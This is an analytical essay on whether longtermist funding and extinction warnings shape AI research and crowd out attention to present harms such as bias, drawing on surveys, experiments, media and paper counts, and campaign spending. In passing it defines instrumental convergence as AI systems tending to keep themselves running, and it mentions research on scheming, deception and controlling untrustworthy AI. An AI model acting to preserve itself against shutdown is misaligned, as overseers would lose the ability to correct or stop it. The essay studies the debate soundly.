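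For the youngest recruits, it is hard to separate funding's effect on the size of the field from its effect on what people believe. A 19-year-old who joins a donor-funded student group and later becomes an AI safety researcher enlarges the field, but the group may also be the reason she worries about AI. Comparing researchers' views before and after their first grant would not detect this influence, because it would have come earlier.

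### What the surveys found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the most detailed recent survey on this question. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and fellows of the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a research programme that funded the survey. He received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. About 66% of respondents described themselves as academic researchers, 16% as working in industry and 9% as AI safety researchers.

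Field asked respondents how strongly they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answers to four of the statements show how far apart the groups were.

| Statement | AI safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
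| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers in the survey were much more worried than the other respondents, as one would expect of people who chose to work on safety. But there seem to have been only seven of them, because all nine averages that Field reports for the group are multiples of one seventh. Most of them were also fellows of the programme that paid for the survey. The gap between academia and industry could be chance, because it is small and only about 14 respondents worked in industry.

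Researchers outside safety were worried too. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought such risks are generally overstated. A person can hold both views by thinking the danger is real but exaggerated.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable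 than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises. This is possible, but worry may equally well lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* covers older data in which researchers who had thought more about the effects of human-level AI were more worried about existential risk, but here too the worry may have come first.

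Field's reading experiment avoids this problem because he assigned the readings at random. Each respondent rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts. The texts were an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies; Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future; and, as a baseline, a *Wired* article about AI that does not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect.

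The result is weak evidence against the idea that experts are easily persuaded to fear AI. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, while a fellowship lasts for months and provides a salary, colleagues and a mentor.

Other recent surveys record affiliation in broad terms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered questions in several rounds. Of those who gave their type of organisation, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies. Researchers could use a survey of this size to compare priorities across employers, although nine people from frontier companies are too few to reveal much about their industry.

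None of these surveys reports who funded the respondents' research. Type of employer is a poor substitute, since one professor may have government grants while another at the same university has money from Coefficient Giving or Google. The surveys therefore can't show whether longtermist funding makes researchers more worried.

Researchers can also influence donors. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists which work on AI reliability and security would most reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Its stated purpose was to guide philanthropic and government funders. If a funder follows such advice, its grants will match the experts' priorities without having changed them.

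### Company money and AI ethics

Researchers who study present harms also face pressure from funders and employers, and the companies have far more money than longtermists do. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can publish in mainstream venues. Their evidence includes the contributors' experience. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often found the contributors' papers too negative or too sweeping about the computing community, or had discouraged them from writing about power. Those comments may reflect industry influence, but reviewers also say such things about papers that really are too sweeping.

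Gebru's forced departure from Google after her paper on language models is more direct evidence. She told the Truthdig audience that Meredith Whittaker, another critic inside Google, was pushed out for speaking about the company's military use of AI. Longtermist donors can decline to renew a grant, but an employer can also control a researcher's salary, her access to systems and what she may publish. These cases show that companies can punish research they dislike, but not how many ethics researchers avoid certain subjects or whether a company grant has the same effect as a company job.

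Funding also affects which methods researchers can afford. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which covers both AI safety and AI ethics, notes that a computational paper can cost less than a thousand dollars, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. It also finds that AI safety fellowships train junior researchers well but reproduce the field's narrow range of methods. A young researcher who wants to study how chatbots affect their users may therefore end up testing the chatbots instead, even if no donor asked for that.

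### Hinton and Bengio

Gebru's best-known examples of researchers who changed their minds are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both, by her account, came to the subject from outside the TESCREAL bundle. She knew Bengio personally, and his brother had been her manager. In the Truthdig conversation, she said that Bengio talked to Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and "all of a sudden, he's in full-blown Doomer mode". She connected Hinton's change to his former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. She also wondered whether scientists adopt such views because they want to feel important.

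Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio attribute their worries about AI to advances in language models. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he gave his growing concern about AI as the main reason. He said in interviews at the time that recent language models had made him think digital minds might be better learners than biological ones. Many copies of a model can each learn something different and share it at once, which human brains can't do. Bengio has written that ChatGPT led him to think human-level AI might be much closer than he had assumed.

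People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, but the timing fits these explanations better than Gebru's. Sutskever had been at OpenAI since 2015, so Hinton's contact with him cannot by itself explain a change in 2023. Torres recalled in the same conversation that longtermists had struggled for years to get Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously. The new language models appeared long after the arguments and the people making them. Bengio's brother, who was presumably at least as close to him as Tegmark, holds the opposite view.

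Gebru may still be right that Bengio's conversation with Tegmark mattered. Bengio signed the March 2023 open letter from Tegmark's institute calling for a pause in AI development, and someone alarmed by ChatGPT might well turn to people who already had a theory of where it would lead. But Gebru did not say what Tegmark told Bengio or why it was convincing.

Neither case is much evidence about the effect of funding. Gebru attributes both men's worries to friends and colleagues rather than grants, and as two of the most famous scientists in AI, they had little need for longtermist money. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic is in a much weaker position, particularly if the only fellowship on offer is in AI safety.

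## Whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms

When scientists as famous as Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, journalists and politicians listen. The critics think this attention comes at the expense of people whom AI harms today. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* took a similar view, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, is partly a reply to that editorial.

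Some people who warn of extinction rank present harms lower. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva and Oduro, *Whose Safety?*, 2026). Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that the prospect of machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". These remarks support Gebru's account of how Hinton responded to her concerns on CNN. But such a ranking draws attention or resources away from present harms only if people act on it.

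### What would count as displacement

Displacement occurs when concern about extinction causes present harms to get less attention, money or regulation than they otherwise would. Nobody can observe how much they would have received without that concern.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 stories about discrimination, privacy and other present harms in one year. The next year it starts covering extinction, and publishes 150 stories about present harms. If it would otherwise have published 200, the extinction coverage has displaced 50. If it would otherwise have published 120, the extinction coverage has led to 30 more, perhaps because readers drawn in by the extinction stories became interested in AI generally.

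Defenders can't refute the critics just by showing that attention to present harms has grown, since it might have grown faster without concern about extinction. Critics also need more evidence than a smaller share of attention for present harms, because total attention may have increased.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that harms AI already causes can make an existential catastrophe more likely, even if nobody builds AGI. For example, rivalry over AI could make governments less willing to cooperate and more likely to go to war. Someone who fears extinction and accepts this argument has a reason to work on some present harms. But they would choose which ones by their effect on humanity's chances of survival, so a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error would probably still be a low priority.

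### Four supposed effects of extinction talk

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful reconstruction of the critics' claim, although its seven authors reject it. The paper collects versions of the claim from the press and sets them out as a formal argument. One author, Risto Uuk, works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute and therefore has an interest in the answer. The others work at European universities and a Belgian military academy.

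Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument has two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies direct public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it does these things, it distracts people from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

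Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and also made people more worried about extinction. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms too. ChatGPT is a plausible common cause, but executives' talk of all-powerful machines could also have attracted some extra money. As a counterexample, Swoboda and colleagues cite academic work on AI and biological weapons, which does not describe AI as all-powerful, but investors are more likely to listen to chief executives than to academics.

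Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society, as well as AI executives, signed the best-known statement on extinction risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. They attribute AI executives' prominence in the debate to wealth and power. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates about their own products while playing down the dangers, so executives can dominate a debate without any talk of extinction. The comparison does not explain why some AI executives, unlike tobacco executives, emphasise how dangerous their product could become.

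Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards future risks. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks. Swoboda and colleagues think this suggests that OpenAI would rather people did not discuss any harms. They also think talking about extinction would be a risky strategy for companies, because frightened voters might demand more regulation now. But Google and OpenAI are only two examples, and both are consistent with the critics' claim, since a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer that lawmakers think about superintelligence.

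To the claim about lawmakers, they reply that American politicians were still acting on present harms such as deepfakes in 2024.

Swoboda and colleagues object to the second premise on the more general ground that attention is not always zero-sum. They cite evidence that searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew while concern about extinction was rising. This makes a large fall in attention unlikely, but interest might have grown more without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be "some" distraction. For instance, people who worry about bias may want companies to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while people who worry about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce that risk. If a company will pay for only one kind of work, one group's concern will go unaddressed.

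They conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported". This seems right about the argument they reconstructed, but the claim may still be true. They also say they were less concerned with being faithful to any particular critic, and their four effects, which are all about companies, investors and politics, leave out something important to Gebru. She complained about the effect on research, saying that believers in AGI were stopping her from doing her job.

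### What extinction headlines do to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms in people's opinions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

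The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

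Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI could cause each outcome ("capability"), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The last column uses Hoes and Gilardi's correction for multiple tests, because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and three or four of these would probably look significant by chance.

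| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
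| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not (P = 0.051) |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. On most measures, they did not make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study they made people slightly more worried about what AI could do. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they read.

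The exception is the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower. That is the pattern displacement would produce, in which readers still expect discrimination or job losses but think they matter less. The third study had more participants and found no such fall, so the result may well have been chance. But the studies also differed in method, since participants in the second rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the third rated them all. The article's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

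A bigger limitation is that participants can give every risk a ten, while an editor with one front page or a dean with one post to fill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, while the critics object to years of coverage.

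Even a perfect experiment on readers would not show how institutions behave. A regulator could move half its staff from present harms to a new office for catastrophic risk, even if every voter remained as worried about discrimination as before. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise take the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open questions about funding, regulation and institutions' agendas. Public opinion is still relevant, because editors and politicians follow it to some extent. Institutions would probably neglect present harms if readers lost interest in them, but the experiments make such a loss of interest less plausible.

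For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and policy organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. If they are right, even a campaigner who cares mainly about extinction has a reason to talk about present harms. However, relationships and mental health are not the subjects Gebru says people neglect, and a campaign about them would do little for data workers in Kenya.

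### What the news covers

Newspapers have to choose what to print, so their coverage is a better test of scarce attention than ratings are. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has documented journalists' tendency to emphasize claims about extinction. But some articles may not be typical of the news as a whole, and the available counts differ.

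Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) produced the largest count, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, kept those from national news outlets, and retrieved the text of 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They used a language model to list every negative impact of AI that each article reported, which yielded 47,731 impacts from 16,312 articles. Societal risks made up 50.6% of the impacts, and existential risks about 7%. Legal and rights-related risks, harmful content and effects on people's thinking also ranked above existential risks, and only environmental risks ranked lower.

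*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of six countries, finds that the news emphasizes tangible harms to society, such as misinformation, more than academic papers on AI risk do.

In Spain, extinction seems to have received much more coverage. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 articles about AI that six Spanish news outlets published in the year after ChatGPT's release. They found 547 statements about a risk to something or someone in particular. The largest category was risks to civilisation and humanity, with 152 statements (27.7%), followed by risks to individuals (145), the economy (98) and social groups (57). Only five statements were about risks to the environment.

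The results differ partly because the studies used different methods. García-Orosa and colleagues searched for the Spanish word for "risk". This finds articles that mention "existential risk" but can miss a report about an algorithm that wrongly denied someone a benefit, because a journalist would describe that as an event, not a risk. The larger study used a language model to identify negative impacts, whatever words the journalist used. The Spanish study also covers only one year, which included the most famous warnings, while the larger study covers nearly three. Even in the Spanish articles, 72% of the statements were about something other than civilisation and humanity.

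These counts make it hard to argue that extinction dominated the news, but they do not show whether it displaced coverage of present harms. The articles behind a 7% share could have replaced articles about discrimination or articles unrelated to AI. The Spanish figures suggest that space for AI was not fixed, because the six outlets published 98 articles about it in December 2022 and 411 in November 2023. García-Orosa and colleagues nevertheless suspect that some technology executives promote distant risks to divert attention from immediate ones. Their data show who talked about which risks, but not what journalists would otherwise have written about.

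A better test would compare coverage before and after the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction suddenly multiplied. If those warnings displaced other coverage, stories about present harms should have become rarer just afterwards, at least compared with the earlier trend. Allaham and colleagues analyzed articles from the months before and after, but they compared coverage by region and by the political leaning of the news outlet.

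### What AI researchers publish

Mírian Silva, who held a research fellowship with the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Serena Oduro, of Data & Society, accept Gebru and Torres's account of the TESCREAL movements and argue that AI safety ignores harm to Black people. To study what researchers publish, they used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing, and three ethics and society.

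There were few papers on AI safety in 2020 and still only 160 in 2023. The number rose to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when it passed the number on ethics.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) | 4.1 times |

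The conferences nearly tripled in size, so ethics would have had about 920 papers in 2025 if it had kept its 2020 share. It had nearly 300 more. Safety and ethics together grew from 5% to 12% of all papers. Since both gained share, safety's larger share over the whole period came from other subjects in machine learning.

Silva and Oduro counted 4,226 ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. Subtracting the first and last years leaves 2,695 for 2021 to 2024, or 6.4% of the papers the conferences accepted in those four years. The share of ethics papers therefore rose after 2020 and had fallen slightly by 2025. If the share had been 6.4% in 2025, there would have been about 75 more ethics papers that year.

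The recent fall is larger at the machine learning and language conferences, which host almost all safety papers. In 2025 these conferences accepted 836 ethics papers, or 4.2% of their total, and 1,255 safety papers, or 6.4%. Silva and Oduro's other figures imply that the ethics share was down from an average of close to 5% in 2023–24, but still above the average of 3% to 4% in 2020–22, before ChatGPT. The fall amounts to about 100 papers, in a year when the number of safety papers more than doubled.

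This is the best sign of displacement in the paper counts, since ethics declined at the conferences where safety was growing fastest. But the decline covers only one year, after several years of growth, and it could have another cause. Silva and Oduro mention that research associated with diversity, equity and inclusion has come under attack. These attacks may have discouraged some researchers from studying discrimination, regardless of the growth in AI safety.

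Critics could also reply that a roughly constant share is itself a sign of displacement. Millions of people began using chatbots halfway through this period, so one might have expected research on AI's harms to people to grow as fast as research on safety. Perhaps it didn't because students who might have studied fairness chose alignment instead. Paper counts can't settle this, because they don't show what safety researchers would otherwise have worked on. To find out, someone could follow researchers who published on ethics before 2023 to see how many moved to safety, and ask new safety researchers what else they had considered.

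### How the labels affect the result

Silva and Oduro also found that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The safety figure hardly changed as the field grew. Much of the gap follows from the definitions, so it is not strong evidence that safety researchers don't care about people.

The language model assigned each paper to exactly one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper on racial bias in a chatbot would normally count as ethics, unless it treated the bias mainly as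 a safety problem of the most advanced models. A paper classified as ethics adds to the count of ethics papers and doesn't raise the share of safety papers that mention harm to people, even if the researcher who wrote it considers her work safety research.

The rule for counting harms widens the gap further. Silva and Oduro did not count an abstract as mentioning harm to people if it mentioned only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in general. An abstract about stopping an AI system from killing everyone might count as mentioning no harm to people. The 11% figure measures how often safety papers mention the kinds of harm that AI ethics studies, and a low figure is to be expected because the model had already put most papers about those harms in the other class.

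Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety because AI companies use it in their own safety frameworks, and they acknowledge that it makes race research fall under ethics partly "by construction". They therefore also recorded the vocabulary each abstract uses, regardless of how the paper was classified. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. This is better evidence that researchers treat racism and safety as separate subjects. But it doesn't show that work on safety displaces work on racism, and the number of race-focused papers grew slightly faster than the number of ethics papers.

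The definitions also affect how to interpret the growth in safety research. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 safety papers in six years, or 1.3%, are mainly about the topics closest to the fear of extinction: controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks. There were about 150 ethics papers for each of these 28 papers.

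Most of the work that overtook ethics in 2025 was technical work on language models, and much of it would be useful to someone who has never worried about extinction. For example, a company needs red-teaming to stop its chatbot from insulting customers. The critics can answer that longtermist donors paid to train many of the people who do this work, and that these researchers chose it because they worry about extinction, even if they don't mention that in their abstracts. Silva and Oduro's count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, where work on catastrophic risks may be more common.

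*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broader definition of safety than Silva and Oduro's, one that includes robustness and explanation. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and their own method classed only 27% of them that way. Under the broader definition, safety and ethics were already almost equal over the six years, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. The date when safety overtook ethics therefore depends on how safety is defined.

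Even under Silva and Oduro's own definition, the overall lead in 2025 is only 69 papers out of about 2,500. When they checked their work with a second language model, the two models gave different answers about 15% of the time on whether a paper was really about ethics or safety or only mentioned it. Errors on that scale could reverse the lead. The lead at the machine learning and language conferences is 419 papers, which is much less likely to be the result of error. Neither problem casts much doubt on the rapid growth of safety since 2023.

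### Two groups of authors

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of them. They report that 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same field. The two fields, safety and ethics, are similar in size, so about half of collaborations would stay within one field if authors chose partners at random.

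Some of their other results suggest a less dramatic split. They emphasise that a few people connect the two fields, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration is a feature of the network as a whole. They also counted how many pairs of authors are linked by a chain of at most five collaborations. The figure is 17% for pairs with one author from each field, below the 21.5% they would expect by chance, but it is only 15% for pairs of ethics authors. Ethics authors are therefore slightly harder to connect to each other than to safety authors. In the network as a whole, 51% of authors had written papers whose keywords came from both fields.

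Roytburg and Miller describe the displacement claim as one of the tensions behind this divide, but decline to judge it. Their network data can't settle it either. If the two fields recruit different people, safety may have grown without taking anyone from ethics, and the divide would count against displacement. But the two groups may still compete for the same university posts and conference places, and a committee of safety researchers might favour its own subject. They also measured the divide over six years as a whole, so their results don't show whether it widened as safety grew.

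The divide between safety and ethics researchers can harm people even if concern about extinction has not displaced concern about present harms. Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that methods meant to make language models safer, such as filters for toxic language, work badly for speakers of African American English. The filters may treat ordinary speech as abuse. The researchers who discovered this presented it as an ethics problem. A safety researcher who builds such a filter and works only with other safety researchers could easily miss it.

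## What talk of extinction does for companies and lawmakers

The critics also think AI companies benefit from deciding what counts as safety, which Gebru and Torres call "co-opting safety". According to Jaiswal's summary of their paper, they argue that a company trying to build AGI can call itself an "AI safety" organisation while it releases unsafe products, gathers power and avoids blame for harm it has already caused. The charge is about how such talk benefits a company, so it could be true even if the executives sincerely fear extinction.

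The post *AGI Hype* describes how companies might gain. Lawmakers can write rules for narrow AI (tools for well-defined tasks) or for AGI, which may or may not arrive.

| | Rules target narrow AI | Rules target AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | The rules don't fit the new technology. Effect on industry unclear | The rules may help. Effect on industry unclear |
| AGI does not arrive | The rules limit real products. Bad for industry | Real products face few limits. Good for industry |

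The industry's reason to prefer rules about AGI comes entirely from the table's bottom row, so it is weaker for a company that expects to build AGI soon. The table also leaves out the case in which lawmakers write both kinds of rule. A rule that lawmakers wrote with future systems in mind may also bind present ones. California's law on catastrophic risk, for example, already applies to the companies that make the largest models.

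### The critics' cases

Gebru's main example is the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs. She told the Truthdig audience that OpenAI was exploiting them while its leaders wrote about a coming utopia and announced a large team to align AGI. The workers did the job for a contractor called Sama from November 2021 to early 2022, and *Time* reported in January 2023 that they took home about $2 an hour at most. OpenAI didn't announce the alignment team until July 2023, more than a year after the work ended. But the company had promised since its founding to build AI for the benefit of humanity, so Gebru is right that the promises and the harm overlapped.

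The workers were labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to make its product safer for users, but nobody protected the workers themselves. It is less clear that talk of extinction helped OpenAI get away with this. Facebook found cheap labour through the same contractor in Nairobi without warning anyone about superintelligence, and the people who moderated its posts there made similar complaints about pay and trauma.

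Her case against Elon Musk depends more on dates. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to Gebru, he announced his own AI company "the next day". He did not present xAI to the public until 12 July, almost four months after the letter's date of 22 March, but he had registered the company in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter.

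Musk already had his company when he signed the letter calling for a pause, which makes him look worse than Gebru's version does. If he had started the company afterward, as she has it, he might have changed his mind in between. A pause would also have given his company, a latecomer, time to catch up with OpenAI. This is good evidence about Musk, but Bengio and thousands of others signed without having a rival company to protect, so it is poor evidence about the letter.

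Gebru says Musk warns of an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading AI company. By her account, he did so when Google bought DeepMind, before he helped found OpenAI, and again when Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI. The order of events broadly supports her, though she makes the earlier ones sound closer together than they were. In October 2014 Musk compared AI to summoning a demon, and OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015.

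OpenAI's dealings with lawmakers fit the charge better. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that government should regulate powerful AI, and proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Eight days later he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. He withdrew the remark within days. Gebru's advice to be sceptical of firms that ask for regulation and then complain about it seems sound here, though a company can consistently want one law and object to another.

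She also mentioned OpenAI's tool for detecting AI-written text, which the company withdrew in 2023 with less publicity than it had given its other products. People had used such detectors to accuse students of cheating, sometimes falsely. This overselling would have been just as harmful if nobody at OpenAI had ever mentioned extinction.

Two academic papers look for the same strategy in what the companies publish. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares essays about the future that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published within weeks of each other in 2024. Both men make prophecies while denying that they are prophets. Both present AGI as the next stage of history, fold their concessions about risk into a hopeful story, and make their firms seem indispensable to a good outcome without mentioning that the firms sell anything. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in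 Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about a distant future can keep investors interested for years because they are almost impossible to check, and that they also make regulation seem obsolete and companies seem the proper guardians of technology.

Barkett acknowledges that this method cannot show whether readers are persuaded. Two essays are also a small sample, and both are mainly about how good the future could be. If the essays give the companies authority, they do so more by promising abundance than by raising fears of extinction. That fits the critics' wider claim that promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse reinforce each other, but it doesn't support blaming people who only warn of extinction.

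### What company safety rules cover

Large AI developers publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them hold back a model or add safeguards. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks mostly cover the same three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control. For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold, and if a model crosses it, the company strengthens protections or may not release the model.

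Most of the frameworks have no such threshold for discrimination, so they don't require a company to act if a model systematically disadvantages Black users in housing, employment or the criminal legal system. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. The chip maker NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

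Despite the gap, several companies test their models for bias and publish the results at release. A threshold also makes more sense for an ability that a model either has or lacks, such as helping someone make a pathogen, than for bias, which all language models have to some extent. Discrimination in hiring or lending is already illegal in many countries, whatever a company's framework covers.

But a threshold could also measure how much worse a model treats one group than another, and NVIDIA's framework shows that a company can cover discrimination in its rules. A bad result on a weapons test can stop a release, but without such a rule, a bad result on a bias test is only recorded. Silva and Oduro add that frameworks influence which tests researchers build, and so which research gets funded and published.

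The two exceptions give some support to the critics' claim that a preoccupation with extinction narrows a company's idea of safety. Neither company presents itself mainly as humanity's protector against superintelligence, and Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has called talk of doomsday a distraction from present dangers. But two companies are too few to establish the claim, and both sell mostly to other businesses, which may worry more about being sued for discrimination.

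### Fellows in Washington

Donors who fear extinction also pay for policy advice. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Metcalf's complaint about congressional fellowships refers to this kind of spending.

Congressional offices have small budgets and few people who understand AI, so a fellow who has that expertise and is paid by someone else is very useful to them. The fellow may brief a senator before a hearing, suggest witnesses or comment on a draft bill. A donor could therefore influence lawmakers by choosing fellows who already share its priorities, without asking them to say anything in particular. The same selection effect makes it hard to tell how funding influences researchers.

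Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were also helping to fund congressional AI fellows, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The critics have good grounds to object to both longtermist and corporate funding of fellows. But to show that the longtermist fellows displaced work on present harms, someone would have to compare what their offices did with what similar offices did without them.

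### Campaign money on both sides

Political spending in 2025 and 2026 was much larger. It was also easier to trace, because American super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, must disclose their donors. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two rival networks.

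Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described its strategy as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

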